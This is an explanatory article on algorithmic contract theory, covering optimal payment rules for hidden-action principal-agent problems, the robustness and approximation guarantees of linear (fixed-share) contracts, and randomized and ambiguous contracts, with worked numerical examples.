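# Algorithmic Contract Design and Paying Agents That Learn

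## What is a contract for hidden work, and how is the best one computed?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone for work the payer cannot watch. Algorithmic contract design is the study of the same problem in computer science. Researchers in this field ask which payment rules are best, how much computation it takes to find them, how a payer can learn a good rule from experience, and what changes when the worker is a learning algorithm.

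*Algorithmic Contract Theory* by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) opens with a website owner who hires a freelance designer online. If she pays a flat fee, the designer earns the same for a careless job as for a careful one, and she cannot tell how much effort went in. Ratings on the platform help little because so many are inflated. She can see how many people visit the site and how many buy something, so she could pay for those results instead. But a good site sometimes fails and a poor one sometimes does well, so she has to set a payment for each result she might see, knowing that the designer will use the offer to decide how much effort is worthwhile.

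Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action, because the website owner does not know what the designer does. An auctioneer has a different problem, which is not knowing what the bidders would be willing to pay. "Smart contracts" are a largely separate topic, since they are programs that automatically carry out an agreement on a blockchain, whatever its terms. The newest case of hidden action is work that a business gives to an AI system. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that AI providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text), so a brand pays the same whether or not its marketing campaign sells anything.

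### The model

The principal wants work done, and the agent does it. The agent can take any one of $n$ actions. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i \ge 0$ and leads to one of $m$ outcomes, with probability $q_{ij}$ for outcome $j$. Outcome $j$ is worth $r_j$ to the principal, so the expected reward of action $i$ is $R_i = \sum_j q_{ij} r_j$. Both sides know all these numbers. The principal sees the outcome but not the action.

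The principal first offers a contract, which is a list of payments $t = (t_1, \dots, t_m)$, one for each outcome. If the agent accepts, it chooses an action, the action leads to a random outcome $j$, and the principal pays $t_j$. The agent's expected payment for action $i$ is $P_i = \sum_j q_{ij} t_j$. In expectation, the agent nets $P_i - c_i$ and the principal keeps $R_i - P_i$. These add up to $R_i - c_i$, the welfare of the action. The contract therefore determines both the total welfare, through the action the agent chooses, and how it is divided.

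The model also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs. The agent takes the action with the highest expected net gain. Economists call such an action incentive compatible. If several actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one the principal prefers. Payments go only from principal to agent ($t_j \ge 0$), a rule known as limited liability. One action costs the agent nothing, so an agent that signs can always avoid a loss by taking it.

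The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues runs on one small example:

| | outcome 1, worth 0 | outcome 2, worth 1 | outcome 3, worth 7 | cost $c_i$ | expected reward $R_i$ | welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the principal offers the contract $(0, 1, 3)$, which pays nothing for the first outcome, 1 for the second, and 3 for the third. Action 2 gives the agent an expected payment of 2, or a net gain of 1 after its cost of 1. Action 3 gives an expected payment of 8/3, or a net gain of 2/3 after its cost of 2. So the agent takes action 2, and the principal keeps $4 - 2 = 2$ on average.

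Now she removes the payment for the middle outcome and offers $(0, 0, 3)$. Action 2 is now worth $3/2 - 1 = 1/2$ to the agent and action 3 is worth $5/2 - 2 = 1/2$. The agent is indifferent and breaks the tie in the principal's favor, so he takes action 3 and she keeps $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$. Removing a payment has increased the agent's effort. This result depends on the tie-breaking rule, but the dependence is fairly harmless. If she raised the last payment from 3 to 3.01, the agent would strictly prefer action 3, and her expected payment would rise by less than 0.01.

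Without limited liability, the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative, the problem would be trivial. The principal could sell the project to the agent for 4, the highest welfare available, and let the agent collect the rewards. As a contract, this is $(-4, -3, 3)$. The agent would choose action 3 and break even on average, while the principal would receive 4 whatever happened. One time in six, though, the agent would pay 4, spend 2 on the work and get back only 1. Salespeople do not usually accept such deals, and limited liability excludes them. (Much of the older economic literature excludes them by assuming that the agent dislikes risk.) The rule suits a freelancer better than a large firm that could afford to pay damages. In the example it costs the principal 0.5, because if she could watch the agent she would pay exactly 2 for action 3 and keep 4.

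### Finding the cheapest payments

To find the best contract, the principal can take one action at a time and ask for the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose it. For action $i$ this is the problem

$$\min_{t}\ \sum_j q_{ij}t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \ \ge\ \sum_j q_{i'j}t_j - c_{i'} \ \text{ for all } i' \neq i, \qquad t_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j.$$

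The first line of constraints makes action $i$ at least as good for the agent as every other action, and the second imposes limited liability. The quantity to minimise and the constraints involve only weighted sums of the unknown payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

For action 3 in the example, the comparison with action 2 simplifies to $t_3 \ge t_2 + 3$. Each unit the principal promises for the middle outcome requires another unit for the top one, so the best choice is $t_2 = 0$ and $t_3 = 3$. The expected payment is then 2.5, which more than covers the cost of 2, so the agent also prefers action 3 to doing nothing. No contract does better, because the expected payment is $t_2/6 + 5t_3/6$ and the constraint forces $t_3$ to be at least 3, so the payment is at least five sixths of 3, or 2.5. Every linear program has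 a companion program, its dual, which gives the strongest bound of this sort. If the original program has a solution, this bound equals its optimum.

The same calculation for action 2 gives $(0, 2, 0)$, with an expected payment of 1, which leaves the principal 3. Action 1 needs no payment and yields nothing. Of 0, 3 and 3.5, she prefers 3.5, so she offers $(0, 0, 3)$.

Solving the $n$ programs is enough because any contract leads the agent to some action $i$, and its expected payment is at least the minimum found by the program for action $i$. No contract can therefore beat the best of the $n$ answers. Under the tie-breaking rule, an agent who is indifferent would depart from the intended action only if the principal gained from it. But then that other action, with its own cheapest payments, would have won the comparison. Dütting and colleagues credit the method in substance to a 1983 economics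 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

It also follows from these linear programs that, with $n$ actions and $m$ outcomes, some optimal contract pays for at most $n - 1$ outcomes. If a program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where at least $m$ constraints hold with equality. Only $n - 1$ of the constraints compare actions. The rest have the form $t_j \ge 0$, so at least $m - n + 1$ payments are zero. For example, with three actions and a million outcomes, some optimal contract pays for at most two outcomes.

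### Which actions a contract can induce

Some actions cannot be induced by any contract. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that this is true of action $i$ exactly when the agent can choose at random among its other actions in proportions that give every outcome the same probability as action $i$ does, at a lower average cost.

Suppose the running example had a fourth action that produced outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 2/3. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between actions 2 and 3 would produce the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. If the fourth action cost 1.6, no contract could get the agent to choose it. Under any contract, tossing the coin would give the agent the same expected payment at a lower cost, so at least one of actions 2 and 3 would be better for the agent than the fourth. This is true whatever the rewards are,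 so even the most valuable action may be impossible to induce.

The converse, that every action without a cheaper imitation has some contract that induces it, is less obvious. The proof in the 2024 survey by Dütting and colleagues uses the dual. Forget about the size of the payments and ask only whether any payments satisfy the constraints for action $i$. If none do, duality guarantees non-negative weights $\lambda_{i'}$ on the other actions such that

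$$\sum_{i' \neq i} \lambda_{i'}(c_i - c_{i'}) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i' \neq i} \lambda_{i'}(q_{ij} - q_{i'j}) \le 0 \ \text{ for every outcome } j.$$

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities for a random choice among the other actions. The first inequality then means that this random choice costs less on average than action $i$. The second means that it makes every outcome at least as likely as action $i$ does. Since the outcome probabilities add up to one in both cases, they must be equal, so the random choice imitates action $i$ at a lower average cost.

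### Paying for evidence

The clearest view of what an optimal contract pays for comes from an agent with only two actions: shirking (action 1), which is free, and working (action 2), which costs $c$. One bonus is enough. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Contract Theory*, a set of tutorial slides, derive it in a few lines. If the bonus sits on outcome $j$, the agent works as soon as $q_{2j}t_j - c \ge q_{1j}t_j$, so the smallest bonus that does the job is $t_j = c/(q_{2j} - q_{1j})$. The principal's expected payment is then

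$$q_{2j}\,t_j = \frac{c}{1 - q_{1j}/q_{2j}}.$$

The principal pays least if she rewards the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio $q_{2j}/q_{1j}$, which is the outcome's probability if the agent works divided by its probability if the agent shirks. Only this ratio matters to her choice of outcome. Suppose work costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. If a shirker succeeds with probability 0.4, the bonus for success is 2.5 and the expected payment is 2. If a shirker succeeds with probability 0.7, the bonus rises to 10 and the expected payment to 8 for the same work.

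Suppose an outcome never occurs when the agent shirks and occurs one time in a hundred when he works. If working costs him $c$, a bonus of $100c$ on that outcome alone makes him willing to work at an expected payment of just $c$, and the principal keeps the entire welfare. This is true however much or little she values that outcome. The optimal contract bases payments on what outcomes indicate about the agent's action, not on their value to the principal, which is why such payment rules resemble statistical tests.

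The same rule covers the running example, because action 1 leads only to a worthless outcome that the other two actions never produce. Between actions 2 and 3, the best evidence for action 3 is the outcome worth 7, with a ratio of 5/3, and the best evidence for action 2 is the outcome worth 1, with a ratio of 3. This explains the strange contract $(0, 2, 0)$, which pays 2 for a result worth 1 and nothing for a result worth 7. This cannot happen when the only outcomes are failure and success, because the best contract then pays only for success, which amounts to a fixed share of the reward.

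### What is wrong with optimal contracts

With more actions and outcomes, the payments become hard to explain. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with four actions and six outcomes. The last row of the table shows the optimal payments, which induce action 3.

| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
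| action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

This contract pays the agent 3.93 for a result worth 5, about half that for 5.1, and nothing for the best result, 5.2. Only action 4 can produce 5.2, and the principal does not want action 4 because it costs 0.2 more than action 3 and brings in only 0.1 more. But a salesperson on this contract who was about to report 5.2 could earn more by cancelling an order. If the principal insists on payments that never fall as results improve, she can no longer get action 3 for this contract's expected payment of 2.04.

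This example is constructed, so it does not show how often real problems behave this way. It does show that pay can fail to rise with results even when better results are always stronger evidence of costlier actions, a condition that would be enough with only two actions. Economists know further conditions that make pay rise with results when there are more actions, such as costlier actions also having higher welfare, but Dütting and Talgam-Cohen judge them too strong.

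The other weakness is that the principal has to know every probability exactly. The payments in the table leave the agent indifferent between all four actions, with a net gain of about 0.04 from each, so even the slightest error can make it choose the wrong one. In the small example, suppose action 3 really leads to the top outcome with probability 0.8, but the principal believes it is 5/6. Under $(0, 0, 3)$ the agent now gains 0.4 from action 3 and 0.5 from action 2, so it switches to action 2, and the principal keeps 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. Had she known the true probability, she would have offered 3.33 for the top outcome and kept about 3.13. An error of three percentage points costs her a fifth of what she could have had.

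### Where the subject came from, and some tools

The model took shape in economics, with Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper on moral hazard and a 1983 paper by Grossman and Hart. Hart and Holmström received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on contracts. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which compares two research traditions, the computational branch began with "combinatorial agency", a model that Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan used in 2006 to ask which members of a team a principal should pay. Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan then studied how a principal can learn a contract by trial from a stream of online workers, in work first presented in 2014. In 2018 Dütting and colleagues still knew of only three lines of decidedly computational work. Their own paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and the subject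 has grown quickly since. The reference list of the 2026 introduction includes eight papers on contracts from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 meetings of a single algorithms conference, SODA.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the size of its input, which here means the number of actions, the number of outcomes and the number of digits in the data. The $n$ linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. It is an open question whether a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the digits, can find an optimal contract. Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical when there are many outcomes. If the website owner cares which of twenty kinds of visitor came, she faces $2^{20}$ outcomes, over a million, and an algorithm that has to list them all is of little use to her.

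A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for thousands of these problems, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has one. NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst instances, so others may still be easy.

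When the optimal contract is too hard to find or too odd to use, researchers measure how much value a simpler method loses. The approximation ratio is the best achievable value divided by the method's value, in the worst case over all instances. A ratio of 1 means the method is always optimal, and a ratio of 2 means it always secures at least half of the best value. On the running example alone, a principal who used $(0, 1, 3)$ would get 2 instead of 3.5, a ratio of $3.5/2 = 1.75$.

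Regret is the corresponding measure for someone who learns over time. After $T$ rounds, it is the difference between what the best single fixed choice would have earned over those rounds and what the learner earned. In the running example, a principal who offered $(0, 1, 3)$ a hundred times would have an expected regret of 150. Researchers look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

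## How good is a contract that pays a fixed share of the value?

Few employers would write a contract that pays 3.93 for a result worth 5 and nothing for a result worth 5.2. Many pay commission instead. In the model, commission is a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the principal's reward, so $t_j = \alpha r_j$ for every outcome $j$. The agent never earns less for a better result, and the principal has only one number to choose. But she can no longer concentrate payment on the outcomes that are the best evidence of hard work.

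### Finding the best share

Under a linear contract, action $i$ gives the agent an expected net gain of $\alpha R_i - c_i$. Plotted against $\alpha$, this gain is a straight line that starts at $-c_i$ and has slope $R_i$. At each share, the agent takes the action whose line is highest. The highest segments form the upper envelope. The highest line gets steeper as $\alpha$ grows, so a rising share moves the agent through actions of increasing expected reward, cost and welfare. At $\alpha = 1$ he collects the whole reward, so he takes the action with the highest welfare.

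In the running example the lines are $0$, $4\alpha - 1$ and $6\alpha - 2$. The agent takes action 1 below a share of 1/4, action 2 from 1/4 up to 1/2, and action 3 from 1/2 on. Within each stretch the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)R_i$, which falls as $\alpha$ rises, so she should offer the smallest share in the stretch. This means that she only has to check the critical values, where one line on the envelope crosses the next:

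$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i - c_{i-1}}{R_i - R_{i-1}}.$$

A share of 1/4 leaves her $\tfrac34 \cdot 4 = 3$, and a share of 1/2 leaves her $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 3$. Both are less than the 3.5 she gets from the optimal contract, $(0,0,3)$.

Some actions are never the agent's best choice, whatever share he gets. Dütting and colleagues (2018) give an example with three actions that yield guaranteed rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. He would switch from the first action to the second at a share of 1/2, but he already switches to the third at 2/5, so no share gets him to take the second. Paying him 1 for the result worth 3, and nothing for the others, would get him to take it.

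To find the best share, the principal needs only the cost and expected reward of each action. She can still get it wrong. Suppose again that action 3 leads to the top outcome with probability 0.8 instead of 5/6. Its expected reward is then 5.8, and at a share of 1/2 the agent gains 0.9 from action 3 and 1 from action 2. He takes action 2, and she keeps 2 where she expected 3. This is as brittle as the optimal contract was. But the remedy is simple, because an error in one direction is cheap. If she offers 0.56, she keeps about 2.55 under the true probability and 2.64 under the one she believed. An extra hundredth of the share costs her a hundredth of the reward, while a hundredth too little can lose her the action. (The same asymmetry makes a good share far quicker to learn by trial than a good general contract.)

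### How much a fixed share can lose

Suppose the agent can produce a result worth 1 for free or a result worth 3 at a cost of 4/3. The best contract pays 4/3 for the better result and leaves the principal 5/3. A linear contract has to offer a share of 2/3 to get the same work, so it pays 2 and leaves her 1, the same as if she had paid nothing. The linear contract costs more because it also pays the agent for the first unit of value, which he would have produced anyway.

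Dütting and colleagues worked out how large this loss can be. With $n$ actions, the optimal contract never earns more than $n$ times as much as the best linear contract, and in some cases it comes arbitrarily close to $n$ times. If the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to $\log H$. If the highest cost is $C$ times the lowest, it grows in proportion to $\log C$. Each bound holds regardless of the other quantities, so a linear contract can do very badly only if there are many actions and the rewards and costs are both widely spread.

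The proof of the first bound is short. Number the actions on the envelope from 1 to $N$. At the critical value $\alpha_i$ the agent is indifferent between actions $i-1$ and $i$, so the principal gets all of the extra welfare that action $i$ creates:

$$(R_i - c_i) - (R_{i-1} - c_{i-1}) = (1-\alpha_i)(R_i - R_{i-1}) \le (1-\alpha_i)R_i.$$

The right-hand side is what the principal earns by offering the share $\alpha_i$, so it is at most what she earns from the best linear contract. The welfare of the first action is also at most what she earns by offering the share at which the agent starts to take it. Adding up the $N$ steps shows that the highest welfare is at most $N$ times her payoff from the best linear contract. No contract can leave her more than the highest welfare, because the payment has to cover the agent's cost.

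For the bound on rewards, the proof groups actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of two of each other and treats each group as a single step, which weakens the bound by another factor of two. If expected rewards run from 1 to 1,000, there are at most ten groups, so the best linear contract secures at least a twentieth of the highest welfare. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it is weak for five actions but still holds for five million.

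The case that attains the ratio $n$ is worth seeing in numbers. Choose a small $\varepsilon$ and let action $i$ lead with certainty to its own outcome, with reward $R_i = 1/\varepsilon^{i-1}$ and cost $c_i = R_i - i + \varepsilon(i-1)$. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| action | reward | cost | welfare | critical value | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
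| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The principal earns exactly 1 at every critical value, so this is called an equal-revenue instance. If she pays 996.3 for the result worth 1,000 and nothing for the others, she keeps 3.7. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the amount she keeps approaches 4, the number of actions.

The linear contract does badly because the last step, from action 3 to action 4, costs 899.1 and adds 900. The agent will take it only if he gets 99.9% of the added value. A linear contract must then also give him 99.9% of the first 100, so he ends up with 2.7 of the 3.7 in welfare. Since each outcome reveals the action, the whole loss comes from the restriction to a single share.

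Limiting the number of outcomes does not improve the worst case for linear contracts. Dütting and colleagues turn each action into a lottery between 0 and the top reward with the same average. They then give only the costliest action a tiny chance of a slightly better result. A large prize for that rare result gets the agent to take the costliest action for an expected payment equal to its cost, while linear contracts still earn barely more than 1. Allowing every contract whose payments never fall as results improve helps little, since the worst-case ratio is still $n-1$.

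These worst cases are strange, with rewards that grow tenfold at each step and costs that use up nearly all of them. According to the paper that presents them, few if any of the popular versions of the model look like this, but that is a judgement about economists' models, and the paper does not measure the loss in real jobs. The ratio $n$ also depends on an agent who reacts to tiny differences in pay. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers an agent who will settle for an action slightly worse for him than his best, and assumes that he picks the nearly best action that the principal wants. For any fixed amount of slack, some linear contract then secures a constant fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions there are.

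### When the principal is unsure of the agent's costs

So far the principal has known the agent's costs exactly. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Action $i$ takes $\gamma_i$ units of effort, and each unit costs the agent $c$, which is called his type. Only the agent knows his type, but the principal knows how likely each type is.

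A fixed share works well here for a simple reason. Compare an agent whose cost per unit is $\alpha c$ and who gets a share $\alpha$ with an agent whose cost is $c$ and who owns the whole project. The first gains

$$\alpha R_i - \gamma_i \alpha c = \alpha\,(R_i - \gamma_i c)$$

from action $i$, which is $\alpha$ times what the owner gains, so both choose the same action. A principal who offers half the reward therefore gets from each agent the action that would maximise welfare if his costs were twice as high, and she keeps half of what it brings in. What she earns from the cheaper agents makes up for what she loses on the expensive ones, as long as there are enough cheaper agents.

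In their main theorem, let $c_q$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of agents fall below. If agents with costs above $c_q/\alpha$ account for at least a fraction $\eta$ of the highest achievable welfare, a linear contract with share $\alpha$ earns the principal at least $(1-\alpha)\eta q$ of that welfare. Suppose agents with costs above twice the median account for 40% of this welfare. Then a share of 1/2 earns the principal at least $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 \cdot \tfrac12$, or a tenth, of it. The number of actions does not appear in the bound.

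Linear contracts have stronger guarantees for particular cost distributions. If possible costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some linear contract earns the principal at least a quarter of the highest welfare and at least half of what the optimal contract earns. If costs are spread evenly from zero up to a level so high that the principal would not want to employ the most expensive agents, a linear contract is optimal.

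A wide range of possible costs is not enough to satisfy the condition, which depends on the whole situation. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, but the work is worth doing only for agents with costs between 1 and 1.01. The principal then effectively knows the cost of any agent worth hiring, and the loss can again grow in proportion to $n$, though it never exceeds a factor of $n$ for any distribution.

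Alon and colleagues also find new oddities in the optimal contract. The principal can offer the agent a menu of payment rules to choose from, and the best menu may need at least $(n-1)/2$ rules even with only two outcomes. She can also earn less from a more capable group of agents. In their example, the rule that gets an ordinary agent to make a moderate effort would pay a very large amount for the hardest action. Ordinary agents still find that action too costly, but if effort costs a few agents nothing, those agents choose it and the principal has to pay them that amount.

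The authors warn against reading the constants too literally, since a guarantee of a quarter does not mean the principal should expect to lose three quarters. Their main point is that the worst-case loss stops growing with the number of actions once there is enough uncertainty. This conclusion depends on agents differing only in their cost per unit of effort. When agents can also differ in the results their actions lead to, *Bayesian Agency* (2021) proves that the worst-case loss from linear contracts grows at least in proportion to the number of types, even with just two actions.

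### What a share guarantees against unknown actions

A principal may also not know everything the agent could do. A salesperson, for example, may know of shortcuts that his employer has never heard of. In Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any other actions too. She judges a contract by the least it could earn her, whatever those other actions are.

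Suppose she knows of one action, with an expected reward of 4 and a cost of 1, and offers a share $\alpha$. The agent can always take this action and gain $4\alpha - 1$. If he takes some other action, with expected reward $R$ and cost $c$, it must be at least as good for him:

$$\alpha R - c \ \ge\ 4\alpha - 1.$$

Since $c$ cannot be negative, $R$ is at least $4 - 1/\alpha$. The principal keeps a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the reward, so she is sure of at least

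$$(1-\alpha)\left(4 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) = 5 - 4\alpha - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This is greatest at $\alpha = 1/2$, where it equals 1.

| share | agent's assured gain | reward of at least | principal is sure of | principal gets if there are no other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 2.67 | 2/3 | 1 |

The bound is exact. At a share of 1/2, the worst case is a free shortcut with an expected reward just above 2, which gives the agent slightly more than the known action does and leaves the principal about 1. The last column shows what the principal gives up for this protection. If the agent has no shortcut, she gets 2, but would have earned 3 with a share of 1/4. With one known action of reward $R$ and cost $c$, the same calculation gives a best share of $\sqrt{c/R}$ and a guarantee of $(\sqrt{R} - \sqrt{c})^2$.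 If she knows several actions, she sets the share using the one with the highest guarantee.

The guarantee holds because the agent's pay and the principal's profit are fixed fractions of the same reward, so he cannot earn much unless she does too. Other contracts lack this link. In the running example, with all three actions known, a share of about 0.58 guarantees her 1.07. Under $(0,0,3)$ the agent is sure of only 1/2, so a free action that leads to the top outcome slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise to nothing, would attract him and leave her about 2/3. The contract $(0,2,0)$ is worse, because if a free action always produced the outcome worth 1, she would pay him 2 each time and lose 1.

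Carroll's theorem is that no single contract guarantees more than the best linear one. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen sketch the proof with a picture. Each outcome is a dot, with its reward on the horizontal axis and its payment on the vertical axis. Any action, known or unknown, has an average reward and an average payment, which mark a point in the area the dots span. The agent only takes actions that pay at least his assured gain, which rules out the lower part of the area. The next step is to find the remaining point that leaves the principal the least and draw the straight line that just touches the area there. A contract that follows this line pays a fixed sum plus a share of the reward, and it guarantees her at least as much as the original contract. Carroll then shows that some pure share does at least as well.

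A principal who hires repeatedly could learn about the agents' options. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) lets her hire a sequence of agents and see afterwards what each one did, which gives her a reason to experiment with early contracts. Liu considers three ways of extending the worst-case standard over time, and linear contracts remain optimal under all three.

### When the principal knows only the averages

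Dütting and colleagues reach the same conclusion under a different assumption about what the principal doesn't know. She knows every action, its cost, and its expected reward $R_i$, but not the probabilities of the individual outcomes. A linear contract pays $\alpha R_i$ on average whatever those probabilities are, so in the running example she can offer a share of 1/2 and be sure of getting 3 on average.

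The contract $(0,0,3)$ earns the principal 3.5 if the probabilities in the table are right. But suppose action 2 leads to the top outcome with probability 4/7 and action 3 with probability 6/7, and both otherwise produce no reward. The expected rewards are still 4 and 6. The agent now gains 0.71 from action 2 and 0.57 from action 3, so he takes action 2, and the principal keeps 2.29.

The general proof works the same way, using the straight line from the payment for the worst outcome, which is worth 0, to the payment for the best. If the contract is not itself a straight line, some payment in between lies above or below this line. If one lies above, the probabilities could be such that the action the agent takes under the straight line often leads to the overpaid outcome, while the other actions lead only to the two extremes. The agent then takes the same action, and the principal pays more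 for it. If one lies below, the other actions could often lead to the underpaid outcome, while the action taken under the straight line leads only to the extremes. The other actions are then less attractive, so the agent again takes the same action, at the same cost to the principal. Either way, the contract does no better in its worst case than the straight line. Any fixed sum in the straight line doesn't affect what the agent does, so the principal can drop it and pay a pure share.

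Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Carroll's principal knows some actions completely and nothing about the rest, while the principal in the other theorem knows a little about every action. In 2019 Dütting and Talgam-Cohen listed unifying the two results as an open question.

A share can also protect a contract that is not linear. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) shows that shifting the payments towards the principal's rewards makes any contract robust to an agent whose action falls short of his best by up to $\delta$. Each payment $t_j$ becomes $t_j + \lambda(r_j - t_j)$, where $\lambda$ is a small fraction. This adds $\lambda(R_i - P_i)$ to what the agent gains from action $i$, which is $\lambda$ times the principal's original profit from it. So he now loses something by taking an action that would have earned her much less. If he falls short by up to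 $\delta$, her original profit from the action he takes is at most $\delta/\lambda$ below what she had planned, and she keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of that profit. In the running example, $\lambda = 0.1$ turns $(0,0,3)$ into $(0, 0.1, 3.4)$. She now keeps 3.15, and the agent, who had been indifferent, prefers action 3 by 0.1.

### Choosing the share at random

Carroll's theorem compares contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever some best linear contract has a share above zero, the principal can strictly raise her guarantee by drawing the share at random.

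In the example where the known action has reward 4 and cost 1, suppose she offers a share of 1/3 with probability 3/5 and a share of 1/2 with probability 2/5, and the agent sees the share before he chooses. The worst case for a fixed share of 1/2 was a free shortcut worth 2. With that shortcut available, she gets 1 when the share is 1/2 and 4/3 when it is 1/3, for an average of 1.2. The worst case for a fixed share of 1/3 was a free shortcut worth 1. With that shortcut available, she gets 2/3 when the share is 1/3, but when the share is 1/2 the agent prefers the known action and she gets 2. The average is again 1.2.

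No other set of hidden actions gives her a lower expected payoff. Let $R'$ and $R''$ be the expected rewards of the actions he takes at shares 1/3 and 1/2, with costs $c'$ and $c''$. At a share of 1/2 he can guarantee himself 1, so $R''/2 - c'' \ge 1$. At a share of 1/3 he could have taken the second action but chose the first, so $R'/3 - c' \ge R''/3 - c''$. Together these inequalities give $2R' + R'' \ge 6$. Her expected payoff is $\tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac23 R' + \tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac12 R'' = (2R' + R'')/5$, so she gets at least 1.2, compared with the 1 that the best fixed share guarantees.

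Even when the principal chooses a contract at random, linear contracts are the best ones to draw from. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing each contract in the draw with a linear one improves any random scheme. The best scheme draws the share from a continuous range determined by a single number, and it works even if the principal cannot commit to the draw. The gain over a fixed share can be arbitrarily large. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) derives an explicit formula for the best distribution of shares and shows that the gain can be this large even when the principal knows of only one action that takes any effort.

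All of this requires that the agent's hidden options do not depend on which share is drawn. If the worst case could adapt to the drawn share, the principal's guarantee would be no better than with a fixed share. Whether randomizing protects her therefore depends on where her uncertainty comes from.

### Contracts that are vague on purpose

In the last two cases the principal lacked information. In a model that Dütting, Feldman, Daniel Peretz and Larry Samuelson published in *Econometrica* in 2024, she withholds it from the agent. She announces several payment rules but doesn't say which one will apply. The agent judges each action by the rule that would pay him least for it. For the offer to be credible, all the rules must cost her the same, given the action he takes.

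Suppose a careful job costs the agent 1 and produces result A half the time and result B half the time, each worth 4. He also has two free shortcuts, one that produces A half the time and otherwise nothing, and one that does the same with B. An ordinary contract has to pay 2 for A and 2 for B to get the careful job, which leaves the principal 2. Suppose she instead announces that she will pay either 2 for A only or 2 for B only. The careful job pays 1 on average under both rules, which just covers its cost, while each shortcut pays nothing under one of them. The agent does the careful job, and she keeps 3.

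With $n$ actions, an ordinary contract may earn as little as $1/(n-1)$ of what the best vague one earns. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) show in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* that the best vague contract may need up to $n-1$ payment rules, each of which pays for a single outcome. With $k$ rules, the principal can secure at least $1/(n-k)$ of what the best vague contract earns, but using $n-2$ rules instead of $n-1$ can halve her earnings. Finding the best vague contract of a given size is also NP-hard for most sizes between the two extremes. Two rules are enough if better results are always stronger evidence of costlier actions, but the paper describes this as a very strong assumption.

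In the example, the agent can also hedge by tossing a coin between the two shortcuts. This earns him 1/2 on average under either rule, at no cost, so he prefers it to the careful job. To get him to choose the careful job, the principal has to double the prize to 4, which brings her cost back to 2, the same as under the ordinary contract. So her gain from vagueness depends on the agent fearing the worst and not thinking to hedge. Vagueness also doesn't help her with linear contracts. If she announces two possible shares, the smaller one is worse for him whatever he does, so he plans for that one.

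### Is the worst case the right standard?

A share of 1/2 is the right answer to Carroll's question, but few principals would be that pessimistic. The hidden shortcut in Carroll's worst case depends on the principal's offer. It is worth just over 2 if she offers 1/2 and just over 1 if she offers 1/3, whereas a fixed belief about the agent would not change with her offer. If she instead thinks there is one chance in ten that he has a free shortcut worth 2, a share of 1/4 earns her 2.85 on average and a share of 1/2 earns her 2. According to Dütting and colleagues, Carroll does not ask readers to take the model literally, and sees its main contribution as showing how much a principal can guarantee with very little information.

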